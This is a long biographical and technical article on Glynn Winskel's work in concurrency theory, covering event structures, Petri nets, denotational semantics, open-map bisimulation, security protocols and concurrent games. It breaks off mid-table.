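# Glynn Winskel: a career in the theory of concurrent computation

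## The Edinburgh thesis and the idea of an event structure, 1972 to 1983

Glynn Winskel is a British computer scientist who works on the mathematics of computation, especially concurrency, where several parts of a system act at once and some of their actions have no fixed order. He helped found the theory of event structures, which treats a process as a set of events in which some events depend on others and some rule others out. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Glynn Winskel FRS*, this early work is now widely used, for instance in verifying cryptographic protocols and in chip design.

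The dates below up to 2000 come from Winskel's *Curriculum Vitae* and Academia Europaea's *Glynn Winskel*, and those for Strathclyde and Huawei come from the Royal Society. The last row is based on *Glynn Winskel* (2026), a news item from the Centre for Fundamentals of AI and Computational Theory that gives a Queen Mary contact address.

| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Sep 1979 – Aug 1980 | Research associate | University of Edinburgh |
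| Sep 1980 – Jan 1982 | Visiting lecturer, then Royal Society postdoctoral fellow | Aarhus University (first spell) |
| Mar 1982 – Dec 1983 | Research scientist | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Jan 1984 – Jul 1988 | Lecturer, then reader | University of Cambridge (first spell) |
| Jul 1988 – Oct 2000 | Professor; from 1994 also director of BRICS (Basic Research in Computer Science) | Aarhus University (second spell) |
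| Oct 2000 – 2020 | Professor | University of Cambridge (second spell) |
| From 2020 | Professor | University of Strathclyde |
| 2021 – 2024 | Chief Scientist | Huawei |
| Listed June 2026 | Member of the Centre for Fundamentals of AI and Computational Theory | Queen Mary University of London |

Winskel came to computer science from mathematics. He entered Emmanuel College, Cambridge, in 1972 and took his BA in 1975. In 1976 he took a master's degree at Oxford, specialising in mathematical logic. He then did his doctorate at Edinburgh under Gordon Plotkin. According to Emmanuel College's *Professor Glynn Winskel*, he spent its third year as a research associate on a grant that Plotkin held with Robin Milner. Milner's book on CCS, a calculus for describing processes that communicate, came out in 1980. Winskel had ties to Aarhus before he held a post there. In the acknowledgements to his thesis,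 *Events in Computation* (1980), he thanked its computer science department for hospitality when the town "became a second home", and Mogens Nielsen of Aarhus co-wrote the thesis's central chapter.

### Two theories with no common vocabulary

A semantics is a mathematical account of what a program or process means or does. Dana Scott and Christopher Strachey had founded denotational semantics, which assigns each program a mathematical object and builds the object for a compound program from the objects for its parts. These objects belong to a domain, a partially ordered set of pieces of information, where x lies below y if y contains all the information in x and perhaps more. If a program prints digits for ever, each finite stretch of output is a piece of information, each longer stretch lies above the shorter ones, and the endless output is their limit. Scott's thesis was that computable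 functions are continuous, meaning roughly that a function's value at such a limit is the limit of its values at the finite stages.

Denotational semantics had worked very well for ordinary programming languages, but Winskel wrote that the successful treatments of concurrency had only simulated it by interleaving. If actions a and b happen independently, an interleaving semantics represents them as a choice between a-then-b and b-then-a. It therefore cannot distinguish two independent actions from two that must take turns because they compete for one machine.

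Carl Adam Petri's nets take the opposite approach. A Petri net has a set B of conditions (drawn as circles), a set E of events (drawn as boxes), and arrows F that run from conditions to events or from events to conditions. Tokens mark the conditions that currently hold. An event may fire when every condition with an arrow into it has a token and every condition it leads to is empty. Firing removes the tokens from the first group and puts a token on each condition in the second. Two events that need the same token are in conflict, since only one can use it. If two events are ready to fire and share no conditions, they can fire together, and the net doesn't impose an order on them.

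Nets handled concurrency naturally, but Winskel thought their mathematical foundations were thin. People who use nets in practice write inscriptions on them, for example to specify when an event must occur. These inscriptions are essential to the modelling, but the foundational papers ignored them. Because so little was settled about what a net represents, it was hard to see where the theory needed more structure. More generally, Winskel thought denotational semantics was sometimes "not operational enough" and net theory sometimes "not abstract enough".

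He came to events through a narrower problem than reconciling the two. He wanted to put time into domains so that a program's denotation would also record how long the program takes. Gilles Kahn and Plotkin had already needed something similar in 1975, when they described a class of "concrete" domains for basic inputs and outputs. Winskel later traced the study of event structures in semantics to a by-product of their work, in his survey *Event Structures* (1987).

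### Events, causes and conflicts

In the thesis, an event is atomic, meaning that it has no inner parts and at any time either has or has not occurred. What counts as an event depends on the level of description, and Winskel's examples range from the passing of a message between two programs to the creation of a supernova. An event structure is a triple (E, ≤, #).

- E is a set of events.
- ≤ is a partial order on E, causal dependency. If e′ ≤ e and the two are different, then e cannot occur until e′ has.
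- \# is a symmetric relation, conflict, that no event bears to itself. If e # e′ then at most one of them ever occurs. Conflict passes down the causal order: if e # e′ and e′ ≤ e″, then e # e″.

A state of an event structure is a configuration, a set of events that can have happened by some point. A configuration must contain every event that its members depend on, and no two of its events may conflict. Two distinct events are concurrent when neither depends on the other and they do not conflict, so concurrency needs no separate symbol.

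The current definition, as given in Montacute and Winskel (2024), also requires every event to have only finitely many causes. In the thesis this restriction was optional, though Winskel often imposed it, reasoning that an event which is going to happen must happen at some finite time. Without it, an event could depend on an infinite chain of others, like Achilles catching the tortoise after infinitely many ever-smaller steps.

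A small example shows the machinery at work. A user sends a server a request r. The server answers with a grant g or a denial d, never both. Somewhere else a clock ticks once, t. So r ≤ g, r ≤ d and g # d, and t is unrelated to the rest. There are eight configurations:

| Without the tick | With the tick |
|---|---|
| ∅ | {t} |
| {r} | {r, t} |
| {r, g} | {r, g, t} |
| {r, d} | {r, d, t} |

The set {g} is missing because a grant needs a request, and {r, g, d} is missing because g and d conflict. Two of the eight configurations are maximal, {r, g, t} and {r, d, t}, and they match the only two possible outcomes. An interleaving semantics has six maximal runs instead, because t can come first, second or third in a run with g (t‑r‑g, r‑t‑g and r‑g‑t), and likewise in a run with d. The extra runs differ only in when t occurs, so they add no information about the server. If eight unrelated events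 replace t, there are 1,024 configurations, of which still only two are maximal, but 3,628,800 maximal runs.

Suppose we add an event u, in which the user opens the file, with g ≤ u. Then u conflicts with d by the inheritance rule, as it should.

However, the example cannot express that the server must answer. The process may stop for ever at {r}, because an event structure of this kind specifies only what may happen. The same event structure can therefore describe both a situation where the answer is bound to come and one where it isn't. Winskel knew this and tried to separate the two with "restless" events, which must eventually either occur or lose the chance to. He did not find the attempt convincing, and the same difficulty returned when he wanted to compare one event structure with another.

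### From nets to domains and back

The technical centre of the thesis is a translation between Petri nets, event structures and domains. It begins with a net and its starting tokens. A net may contain loops, so that the same event fires repeatedly, as in a server that returns to its starting state after each answer. Winskel and his co-authors unfold the net into a usually much larger one, an occurrence net, in which each condition stands for a single stay of a token and each event for a single firing. The construction assumes that no event with all its tokens ready is ever blocked because a condition it leads to is already full. They then discard the conditions and keep only the dependencies and conflicts that the conditions had created, which gives an event structure. Finally, they order its configurations by inclusion, so that more events means more information, and this gives a domain.

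The event structure can be recovered from its domain of configurations without loss, because its events correspond to certain elements of the domain, the complete primes. An element p is a complete prime if, whenever p lies below the least upper bound of a set X of elements, p lies below some member of X. In a domain of configurations, the complete primes are exactly the sets [e] = {e′ : e′ ≤ e}, each consisting of an event e and all the events it depends on.

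In the server example the complete primes are {r}, {r, g}, {r, d} and {t}, one for each event. The configuration {r, t} is not a complete prime, because it is the least upper bound of {r} and {t} but lies below neither. Inclusion among the four primes puts r before g and d, and leaves t unordered relative to the other events. No configuration contains both {r, g} and {r, d}, so g and d conflict. A reader could therefore rebuild the whole event structure from the unlabelled diagram of eight points alone.

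The representation theorem states this in general. Write L(E) for the domain of configurations of an event structure E, and P(D) for the event structure of complete primes of a domain D. Then

E ≅ P(L(E)) and D ≅ L(P(D)),

where D ranges over the partial orders that are prime algebraic (every element is the least upper bound of the complete primes below it) and coherent (any set of elements that are compatible two by two has a least upper bound). The two kinds of object carry the same information.

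The link with nets is looser. Every event structure comes from some occurrence net, but many nets can give the same event structure, because event structures leave out the nets' conditions. Winskel devoted the sixth chapter to working out what is lost by omitting them. The nets in the thesis also allow only one token on a condition at a time, and he listed the case of several tokens among the unsolved problems. Van Glabbeek and Plotkin later extended the correspondence to arbitrary nets without self-loops, but they needed a more general kind of event structure.

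This theorem is joint work. Winskel declared that chapter 4, which contains it, and parts of chapter 5 are essentially a paper written with Nielsen and Plotkin for a conference at Evian in 1979. The journal version, *Petri Nets, Event Structures and Domains, Part I*, is by Nielsen, Plotkin and Winskel (1981). Winskel claimed the rest of the thesis as his own work, done under Plotkin's guidance.

A translation is useful if ideas on one side have a meaning on the other, and the best example here is "confusion". Suppose the server can issue a denial without a request, as when an administrator locks everything down. Then d conflicts with g, but only g has to wait for r. If d happens before r, no choice has been made against g, because g was not yet possible. If r happens first, d settles a choice. But r and d are concurrent, so there is no fact about which came first, and therefore none about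 whether a choice was made. Net theorists call this confusion. Winskel and his co-authors proved that the domain of a net is concrete, in Kahn and Plotkin's sense, exactly when the net is free of confusion. Kahn and Plotkin had found the same property independently, through denotational semantics.

Nielsen and colleagues noticed a "curious mismatch" with denotational semantics. A net that describes a single computation gives rise to a whole domain, whereas denotational semantics normally treats a computation as one element of a domain. In the 1987 survey, Winskel reported that the mismatch remained and took it as a sign that the comprehensive theory of events he had hoped for was some way off.

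### The quarrel with Petri over K-density

Winskel used the new machinery to criticise K-density, an axiom of net theory. Petri represented a single run of a computation by a causal net, which has no loops and no conflict. A "case" of such a net is a maximal set of mutually concurrent conditions and events, which Petri took to be a global state of the system. A "sequential process" is a maximal chain, in which each element depends on the one before. K-density requires every case to share an element with every sequential process, so that each global state includes a point in every sequential component of the system. Every finite causal net satisfies the axiom. Petri wanted it to hold for infinite ones too, partly to exclude machines that perform infinitely many steps in a finite time.

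K-density also excludes a net in which an agent makes resource 1 available, then resource 2, then resource 3, and so on forever, and nobody takes any of them. The conditions "resource 1 is available", "resource 2 is available" and so on are all concurrent. No state of the agent can join them, since each state comes before some later resource. The infinite set of these conditions is therefore a case that contains no state of the agent, so K-density fails, though the net seemed harmless to Winskel.

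He replied that the infinite set of resources is not a state, because nobody could ever observe it. He defined an observer as a function that gives each event a time (0, 1, 2 and so on), or ∞ if the event is never seen. Causes must come strictly before effects, and two conflicting events cannot both get finite times. An observable state is the set of events seen before some finite time. With the agent above, only finitely many resources can be seen before any finite time, and the agent is then in some definite state.

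Winskel proved that K-density holds when cases are restricted to the observable ones, for causal nets in which every event has conditions before and after it and no event has arbitrarily long chains of causes. If, in addition, only finitely many agents can be active at any finite time, the original axiom is equivalent to the assumption that every case consisting only of conditions is observable. "But why should all cases be observable?" he asked, and concluded that Petri's axiom was too strong and his notion of state too wide.

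How damaging this is depends on whether Petri held the premises Winskel attributed to him. Petri had put K-density forward without deriving it from anything, so Winskel had to reconstruct an argument for it from published examples, and he was open about that. Winskel's own treatment also assumes that the computation starts from a state where nothing has happened, which a later chapter drops, and that dependent events lie at least one unit of time apart. Still, the example of the agent needs none of this, and it is hard to see what is wrong with it. According to Winskel's thesis, Petri agreed in a letter that the restricted results were in the spirit of the axiom.

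### What the thesis left out

The later chapters apply events to the semantics of functions. This application is less obvious because a function does not visibly happen over time, and the usual ordering on functions, which compares their values point by point, doesn't reflect any process. By putting extra orderings on the events, Winskel built event structures whose configurations represent functions and still describe behaviour in time, and he showed that they match part of a construction by Gérard Berry. He hoped to find a "fully abstract" model of PCF, a small functional programming language. Such a model gives two programs the same meaning exactly when no experiment within the language can distinguish them. He obtained some results for simple functions but left the problem open.

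By his own account, the bigger gap was the lack of a theory of maps (morphisms) between event structures. Without one there is no systematic way to say that one process implements another, forms part of it, or is a coarser description of it. Nielsen and colleagues admitted the same gap in their paper. Winskel blamed both a lack of time and a real obstacle. Suppose a coarse description has one event, "the file is copied", where a finer one has two, "copying starts" and "copying ends". A map ought to send both of the fine events to the coarse one. But if copying starts and never ends, the coarse event has begun and will never finish, which an event by definition cannot do. Ruling this out requires a way to specify that the second event is bound to follow the first, which event structures did not have. Winskel developed a theory of maps within a few years, by a different route.

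The thesis's list of future work also included connecting event structures with Milner's CCS. *Event Structure Semantics for CCS and Related Languages* (1982) did this and gave such languages a meaning without interleaving. A shorter paper from the same year, *An Exercise in Processes with Infinite Pasts*, returned to a subject from the thesis's seventh chapter.

Winskel held the post at Carnegie Mellon from March 1982 to December 1983. The Centre for Fundamentals of AI and Computational Theory's *Publications* lists two of his papers from 1983. *Synchronisation Trees* deals with the branching structures that underlie the interleaving models of CCS, so he was now working on the rival approach as well. *A Note on Powerdomains and Modality* concerns powerdomains, which Plotkin devised to give meanings to programs that make arbitrary choices. Winskel also wrote a departmental report on representing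 a class of lattices, a subject close to the theorem about complete primes. *A New Definition of Morphism on Petri Nets* came out in 1984, soon after he moved to Cambridge, and he probably did at least some of the work for it in Pittsburgh.

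## The textbook, the BRICS centre and a common theory of process models, 1984 to 2000

Winskel became a lecturer at Cambridge in January 1984 and a reader in October 1987. He turned the courses he taught there into a textbook, and in his research from the same years he developed the maps between processes that his thesis had lacked. He also applied semantics to hardware, and his publication list at Academia Europaea includes three papers from 1987 on mathematical models of circuits. In 1988 he moved to Aarhus as a professor.

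### The textbook

MIT Press published *The Formal Semantics of Programming Languages* in January 1993. According to Winskel's CV at Academia Europaea, the book came from lecture notes for two Cambridge courses, supplemented with material he taught at Aarhus.

The early chapters deal with IMP, a small language with five kinds of command. The second chapter, *Introduction to operational semantics*, lists them: skip (do nothing), X := a (assignment), c₀; c₁ (one command after another), if b then c₀ else c₁, and while b do c. IMP has no procedures or concurrency, but defining what a program means still takes some work because a while loop can run for ever.

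Winskel gave IMP three kinds of semantics, and one loop is enough to show how they differ:

while ¬(X = 0) do (Y := Y × X; X := X − 1)

If the loop w starts in the state (X, Y) = (3, 1), its body changes the state to (2, 3), then (1, 6), then (0, 6), where the loop stops.

Operational semantics describes how a program runs. The statement ⟨c, s⟩ → t means that command c, started in state s, ends in state t, and a set of rules determines which of these statements hold. Loops have two rules:

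- If b is false in s, then ⟨while b do c, s⟩ → s.
- If b is true in s, ⟨c, s⟩ → s′ and ⟨while b do c, s′⟩ → t, then ⟨while b do c, s⟩ → t.

The first rule gives ⟨w, (0, 6)⟩ → (0, 6). The body takes (1, 6) to (0, 6), so the second rule gives ⟨w, (1, 6)⟩ → (0, 6). Applying the second rule twice more gives ⟨w, (2, 3)⟩ → (0, 6) and ⟨w, (3, 1)⟩ → (0, 6). If X starts at −1, it moves away from zero for ever, so no finite chain of rules leads to a final state.

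In denotational semantics, the meaning of w is a partial function f from starting states to final states. It must satisfy f(s) = s if X = 0 in s, and f(s) = f(s′) otherwise, where s′ is the state after one pass through the body. The solution is built in steps, starting with the function that is defined nowhere. Substituting this function for f on the right-hand side gives a function defined only where X = 0. Substituting that result gives a function that also covers X = 1. The fourth substitution gives the first function that covers X = 3, and it sends (3, 1) to (0, 6). The limit of these functions sends (x, y) to (0, y × x!) when x is zero or more, and is undefined when x is negative.

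The equation has other solutions. One agrees with the limit wherever X is zero or more but sends every state with a negative X to (0, 0), an answer the program never produces. Winskel therefore takes the least solution, which is defined only where the equation requires it to be.

Axiomatic semantics gives rules for proving things about programs. Tony Hoare's notation {P} c {Q} means that if P holds before c runs and c ends, Q holds afterwards. For a loop, the main task is to find an invariant, a statement that each pass through the body preserves. Here "X ≥ 0 and Y × X! = 6" will do. It holds when X = 3 and Y = 1. If it holds and X is not 0, one pass replaces Y with Y × X and X with X − 1, and (Y × X) × (X − 1)! is still 6. When the loop stops, X = 0, so Y = 6. The proof does not show that the loop stops. The rules also let us prove {X < 0} w {Y = 7}, because w never ends when it starts with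 X < 0.

The book proves that the operational and denotational accounts agree, and that Hoare's rules are sound (every triple they prove is true) and complete (they prove every true triple). The completeness is relative because it assumes the truths of arithmetic, and no proof system can prove all of them.

### Nipkow's machine check

Tobias Nipkow, a computer scientist in Munich who taught from the book, formalized its opening part in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. In *Winskel is (almost) Right*, Nipkow (1996) reported only one serious mistake in the proofs and called this "a tribute to Winskel's thoroughness". In the extended version of 1998, which has the same title, Nipkow states that the work covers the first 100 pages.

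The mistake was in the proof that Hoare's rules are complete. The weakest precondition wp(c, Q) holds in exactly those states from which c, if it ends, ends with Q true. The proof depends on the lemma that, for every command c and every Q, the rules prove {wp(c, Q)} c {Q}. Winskel tried to prove this by induction, assuming the lemma for the body c of a loop and deriving it for the whole loop. Let P be wp(while b do c, Q). Winskel correctly noted that {P and b} c {P} is true, and concluded from the induction assumption that the rules prove it. But the assumption covers only triples that begin with a weakest precondition. Going from "true" to "provable" for any other triple requires the completeness theorem, which he was trying to prove.

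The proof can be repaired in a few lines. The assumption gives a proof of {wp(c, P)} c {P}. Any state in which P and b hold also satisfies wp(c, P), and Hoare's rules allow a stronger precondition to replace a weaker one, so {P and b} c {P} is provable after all. The rule for loops then gives {P} while b do c {P and not b}. Since "P and not b" implies Q, this proves the lemma, and the theorem still holds.

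Nipkow also found a minor slip in a hint for an exercise, where the suggested lemma was too weak because it did not keep track of the number of steps. He left one part of the completeness argument unchecked. Winskel writes P and Q as formulas of arithmetic, so he has to show that such formulas can always express the weakest precondition. Nipkow treated P and Q as properties of states and did not need this step. The 100 pages he covered are less than a third of the 361 pages in the 2001 printing of *The Formal Semantics of Programming Languages*, although Winskel's CV cites Nipkow's article for the statement that "half the book has been mechanically verified".

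The book has Italian (1999), Chinese (2004) and Japanese translations. An undated Academia Europaea entry, apparently from around 2010, credits it with 973 citations and calls it "arguably the major textbook" in its subject. The entry reads like a candidate's own statement of impact, but other evidence also suggests that the book was influential. The bibliography for Isabelle's library on IMP, Winskel's teaching language, lists his book beside *Concrete Semantics with Isabelle/HOL* (2014), a textbook by Nipkow and Gerwin Klein. So the language was still in use two decades later, in a course where a machine checks the proofs.

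### Maps between models

IMP programs do one thing at a time. There was no agreed model for concurrent processes, and Winskel's research from 1984 on was largely an attempt to organise the many rival models.

The definition of a map between event structures in Joyal, Nielsen and Winskel (1994), in *Bisimulation from Open Maps*, written with the Montreal mathematician André Joyal, lets a map ignore some events. A map from E to E′ is a partial function on events that sends every configuration of E to a configuration of E′ and never sends two events in the same configuration to the same event. (The events also carry labels, which the map has to respect.)

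This rules out the map that caused trouble in the thesis, which sent both "copying starts" and "copying ends" to "the file is copied". A map can instead send only "copying ends" there and leave "copying starts" without an image. If copying never ends, the coarser description stays in its initial state. However, these maps do not express that one event consists of several smaller ones. Joyal and colleagues proposed a possible way to express this, but wrote that it needed more work to justify.

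Objects together with maps that can be composed form a category, and category theory can define a construction through its maps alone. Roughly, the parallel composition of two processes starts from their product, the most general process with a map to each of them. This definition works for trees, nets and event structures. In *Models for Concurrency*, Winskel and Nielsen (1994) used the approach to survey the main models and translate between them. The survey became a handbook chapter in 1995.

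Four models were central:

| | May contain loops | Unfolded, without loops |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaving | Transition systems | Synchronisation trees |
| Concurrency explicit | Transition systems with independence | Event structures |

A transition system is a set of states with labelled steps between them. Unfolding it gives a synchronisation tree, with a separate branch for each run. A transition system with independence also specifies which steps do not affect one another. Petri nets are close to this model.

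The translations come in pairs, and in each pair one direction loses nothing. For example, a tree translated into an event structure and back is unchanged. The opposite round trip can lose concurrency. An event structure with two concurrent events, a and b, becomes a tree with two branches, a-then-b and b-then-a. Translating that tree back gives an event structure with four events, none of them concurrent, because a-before-b and a-after-b are now different events. A pair of translations like this, in which the route back is also the best possible approximation in a precise sense, is called a coreflection. One result is that a Petri net semantics for Milner's CCS and a semantics in transition systems with independence unfold to the same event structures.

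In *Models for concurrency* (1996), Sassone, Nielsen and Winskel extended the scheme to eight classes of model by adding a third distinction. This separates models that record when choices are made (branching time) from models that record only the possible sequences of actions (linear time).

### Bisimulation through open maps

The third distinction matters because two processes can allow the same sequences of actions and still behave differently. In CCS notation, a.b means a followed by b, and + means a choice. Compare

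P = a.(b + c) and Q = a.b + a.c.

Suppose a opens a file, b reads it and c writes to it. In P, a user who has opened the file can either read it or write to it. In Q, the file opens as read-only or as write-only, and the user may not be able to choose which. Both processes allow exactly the sequences a, ab and ac.

Bisimulation distinguishes P from Q. Two processes are bisimilar if some relation between their states includes the pair of initial states and, whenever two states are related, each step from either one has a matching step from the other with the same label, and the resulting states are also related. Suppose Q takes the a-step after which only b is possible. P can match it only with its single a-step, after which both b and c are possible. P can then do c but Q cannot, so P and Q are not bisimilar.

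This works for transition systems and trees. By the early 1990s, though, there were many models and even more proposed equivalences, and researchers had usually devised each equivalence for one model. Joyal and colleagues wanted a single definition for all of them. They first choose what counts as a path, meaning a possible history of a process. For trees a path is a sequence of steps. A map f from X to Y carries each path in X to a path in Y, so it shows that Y can do whatever X does. The map is open if the following also holds:

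if p is a path in X, and its image f(p) extends to a longer path q in Y, then p extends in X to a path p′ with f(p′) = q.

The obvious map from Q to P, which sends both a-steps of Q to the one a-step of P, is not open. The path in Q that goes through a to the read-only state doesn't extend by c, but its image in P does, which is the same failure as before.

Under the new definition, two processes are bisimilar if a third process has open maps to both. The third process is necessary because bisimilar processes need not have an open map between them. For example, suppose one tree has two a-branches and one b-branch, and another has one a-branch and two b-branches. An open map must reach every branch of its target, so neither tree has an open map to the other, but a tree with two branches of each kind has open maps to both. Joyal and colleagues proved that, for transition systems, this definition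 coincides with Milner's. If a relation of Milner's kind exists, the related pairs of states form the third process.

The definition is more useful when the notion of path changes. For event structures, a path is a finite set of labelled events with their causal order, known as a pomset. Running a and b concurrently then differs from choosing between a-then-b and b-then-a, because only the concurrent process has a path in which a and b are unordered. Milner's test cannot distinguish the two processes because they are identical as trees.

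Other researchers had already defined an equivalence for event structures, history-preserving bisimulation, in which matched states must have the same causal history. The open-map definition is slightly stricter. When two states match, any earlier configuration reached by removing events from one must also match the corresponding earlier configuration of the other. Joyal and colleagues gave a pair of six-event structures that are equivalent under the old definition but not the new one. The abstraction thus led to a revision of a definition that people were already using, which is perhaps the best evidence that it was worth having.

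They also pointed to a new kind of model, the presheaf. A presheaf lists, for each shape of path, all the runs of the process with that shape, and specifies how longer runs restrict to shorter ones. Gian Luca Cattani took up the idea in a 1999 doctoral thesis under Winskel. Winskel explained in *Relations in Concurrency* (2005) that a general theorem about presheaves shows that translating between trees and event structures preserves bisimulation, without a separate proof for each translation.

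The conference version of this work, *Bisimulation and open maps* (Joyal, Nielsen and Winskel, 1993), was one of three papers to win the 2013 Test-of-Time Award of the Logic in Computer Science conference (LICS), which goes to papers from twenty years before. Cambridge's announcement (Samols, 2013) used the title of the later journal version, *Bisimulation from Open Maps*, which has caused some confusion. The award committee, as quoted by LICS, wrote that later work, largely by Winskel and his collaborators, had "spectacularly vindicated" the hopes for presheaves. Winskel later drew on the same ideas in his theory of games.

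### BRICS

In January 1994 Winskel became the founding director of BRICS, a research centre at the universities of Aarhus and Aalborg. Denmark was already strong in semantics, and the centre was meant to build up two neighbouring subjects, algorithmics (the design and analysis of algorithms) and mathematical logic. At the inauguration on 2 February, Winskel described the three subjects as roughly the "What, How and Why" of computer science (Winskel 1994, *Semantics, Algorithmics and Logic*). Semantics provides models of what a system is, algorithmics provides efficient ways to do things, and logic provides proofs that a system is correct.

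The Danish National Research Foundation, which the state had set up in 1991, funded BRICS. A Danish leaflet from the centre, *Center for Teoretisk Datalogi*, gives the budget as 32.5 million kroner for 1994 to 1998, or 6.5 million a year. The yearly sum was about 1 million US dollars at the exchange rates of the time, or about 870,000 euros at the krone's later rate. So the "over 1 million US dollars a year" in one of Winskel's CVs is about right, and the "1M euro a year" in another is rounded up.

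BRICS planned to host 10 to 15 visiting and temporary researchers at a time, in addition to its core staff, and to devote part of each year to one theme. The first theme was probabilistic proof, in which accepting a tiny chance of error can make an otherwise intractable problem easy. The centre published quickly, and its research reports had reached number 48 by December 1994. It later added an international PhD school, directed by Mogens Nielsen. According to Academia Europaea, the school received another 1.5 million dollars a year, which made it better funded than the original centre.

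Nielsen and Engberg (2001), in *BRICS Newsletter*, counted thirteen doctorates in 2001, on subjects from secure computation among many parties to the testing of real-time systems. They also reported that BRICS had helped start a bioinformatics centre at Aarhus and a centre for embedded software at Aalborg. A blogger in the field, in *ERC Advanced Grant to Glynn Winskel* (2011), credited BRICS with "an enormous influence" on theoretical computer science in Europe and beyond. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Winskel, since Nielsen and Erik Meineche Schmidt were co-directors from the start and Nielsen ran the school.

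Winskel left for Cambridge in 2000, which Nielsen and Engberg called "obviously a big loss". A new contract merged the centre and the school from 2001 until 2006, when the foundation's funding ended.

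## Cambridge, the ERC grant and concurrent games, 2000 to 2020

Winskel returned to Cambridge in October 2000 as professor of computer science and became a fellow of Emmanuel College, where he had been an undergraduate. He soon used events to prove that secrets stay secret on an insecure network. His main project of the period, which came later, was a theory of games in which the players need not take turns.

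### Security protocols as events

In *Events in Security Protocols*, Crazzolara and Winskel (2001) studied the Needham–Schröder–Lowe protocol, which lets two agents, Alice and Bob, identify each other over a network that an attacker can read from and write to. Anyone can encrypt a message with an agent's public key, but only that agent's private key can decrypt it. The protocol also uses two nonces, m and n, numbers that the agents make up afresh and nobody can guess.

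1. Alice sends Bob m and her name, under Bob's key.
2. Bob sends Alice m, n and his name, under Alice's key.
3. Alice sends Bob n, under Bob's key.

An older version left Bob's name out of the second message, and Gavin Lowe found an attack on it. Alice starts a session with a dishonest agent, Eve, who decrypts Alice's message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it to him. Eve cannot read Bob's reply, but she forwards it to Alice. Alice thinks the reply came from Eve and sends back n encrypted with Eve's key. Eve now knows n, and Bob thinks he is talking to Alice.

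To prove that n stays secret in the corrected version, suppose it doesn't. Then some event is the first to put n on the network in a form other than those of messages 2 and 3. That event can't be Eve's if she has neither Alice's nor Bob's private key. She can only join, split, encrypt and decrypt messages already on the network, so she would need a message that already exposes n. The event can't be Alice's either, because she passes n on only after receiving it with the name of the agent she is talking to. The only message of that kind names Bob, so she encrypts n for Bob. The remaining cases are similar, so no event can be the first to expose n, and n stays secret. Without Bob's name, the argument fails at Alice's step, which is where Eve's attack works.

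Two existing methods, strand spaces and Lawrence Paulson's inductive method, already relied on events and their dependencies, but their users had to translate each protocol into events informally. Crazzolara and Winskel designed a small language for protocols, SPL, and gave a Petri net for every program in it, so the events and their dependencies follow from the program text. The net's conditions record how far each agent has got, which names are in use and which messages have been sent. A message condition never loses its token, because anyone can read the message again. They used the net to derive general proof principles, then used these to prove an authentication property, assuming that nobody can break the encryption. They also showed for which protocols the two older methods are sufficient.

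The British Computer Society gave the paper its Brendan Murphy Memorial Award for distributed computing in 2002, according to Academia Europaea.

### The ECSYM project

Winskel held a Royal Society Leverhulme Trust Senior Research Fellowship in 2010–11. In February 2011 the University of Cambridge (2011) announced that the European Research Council had awarded him an Advanced Grant of 2.4 million euros over five years. Ten computer scientists in Europe received Advanced Grants that year, and he was the only one in the UK. The project, *Events, Causality and Symmetry* (ECSYM), ran from May 2011 to April 2017, according to Up2Europe's *Events, Causality and Symmetry*.

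In his proposal in *Events, Causality and Symmetry*, Winskel criticised all three main ways of giving meaning to programs. He argued that denotational semantics had discarded the details of how programs run too early and could not, for instance, handle networks of processes that pass data along channels and make arbitrary choices. Operational semantics was easy to use but lacked mathematical depth, and it usually represented parallelism by interleaving. Causal models, such as Petri nets and event structures, kept appearing in new fields, from systems biology to network fault diagnosis, but had no comprehensive theory.

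Two of the faults in causal models went back to the work of 1979–81. The first, which Winskel, Nielsen and Plotkin had noticed, was that event structures represent types of data and also the processes that compute with them. Winskel now explained this by treating a computation from A to B as an event structure E with two maps, one giving the input in A that each event needs and the other giving the output in B that it produces. A, B and E are all event structures, but the maps distinguish E, the process, from A and B, the types of its input and output.

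The second concerned nets with several tokens on one condition. The tokens are interchangeable, so unfolding such a net produces copies of events that one could swap without changing anything. The unfolding then loses the uniqueness that made it useful for simpler nets. To fix this, Winskel treated symmetry formally and required uniqueness only up to such a swap.

ECSYM had four objectives: a comprehensive semantic theory that includes causal models, new techniques for reasoning about events, the addition of probability and time, and methods for applications such as distributed computing and systems biology. The senior researchers on the team were Marcelo Fiore, Martin Hyland and Andrew Pitts, and the junior ones were Richard Garner, Jonathan Hayman, Chung-Kil Hur and Sam Staton.

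Games were only a sub-project in the proposal. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, says the original hope of including existing work on games "became a central plank of the project". The results it lists are theoretical, and none are in systems biology.

Winskel was a visiting fellow at the Collegium de Lyon in 2017–18 and a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute from 2018 to 2020. His CV lists membership of Academia Europaea.

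### Concurrent games and strategies

Silvain Rideau and Winskel published the theory in 2011. *Games and Strategies as Event Structures* (2016), whose co-authors include Castellan, Clairambault, Rideau and Winskel, gives a fuller account.

A game is an event structure in which each event is a move of either Player or Opponent. Player usually stands for the part of a system that someone can program, and Opponent for its environment. In the server example from the thesis section, the request r and the clock tick t belong to Opponent, while the grant g and the denial d belong to Player. Suppose the server can also write a log entry l at any time after r.

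A strategy for Player is a second event structure S with a map σ from S to the game. The map is defined on every event of S and preserves which player makes each move. S can contain dependencies that the game doesn't. For instance, if a server grants requests only after the clock has ticked, the grant g depends on the tick t in S.

S can also contain several copies of one move. Suppose Player wants to make a move p if Opponent makes either of two moves, o₁ or o₂. An event in S can occur only after all its causes have occurred, so no single event can be triggered by either o₁ or o₂ alone. S therefore has one copy of p that depends on o₁ and another that depends on o₂, and the copies conflict because p can happen only once.

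Programs are built from parts, so strategies have to combine. Following John Conway and André Joyal, Rideau and Winskel define a strategy from game A to game B as a strategy in the game that places B beside A with the two players' roles in A reversed. A strategy from A to B and a strategy from B to C combine in two steps:

1. **Interaction.** The two strategies play against each other on B, where a Player move of one is an Opponent move of the other. A joint state pairs a state of each strategy, with the same moves made in B. The dependencies of both apply together, and pairings in which they form a loop drop out. If each side waits for the other to move first, neither moves, which is a deadlock.
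2. **Hiding.** The moves in B become invisible. Dependencies that ran through them remain, so if a led to b and b led to c, then a still leads to c.

The copycat strategy from a game to itself copies every Opponent move on one side as a Player move on the other. For the server game, it is a relay that repeats the user's r to the server and the server's g to the user. Hiding the traffic between the relay and the server leaves a g that depends on an r, as before.

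A relay like this ought to make no difference. But the definition of a strategy so far is too loose to guarantee that, because it allows Player to impose things on Opponent that no distributed system could enforce. The relay can be slow, so it preserves only one of the four kinds of dependency that a server might add:

| Dependency that the server adds | Example | After the relay |
|---|---|---|
| Player waits for Opponent | g only after t | Kept |
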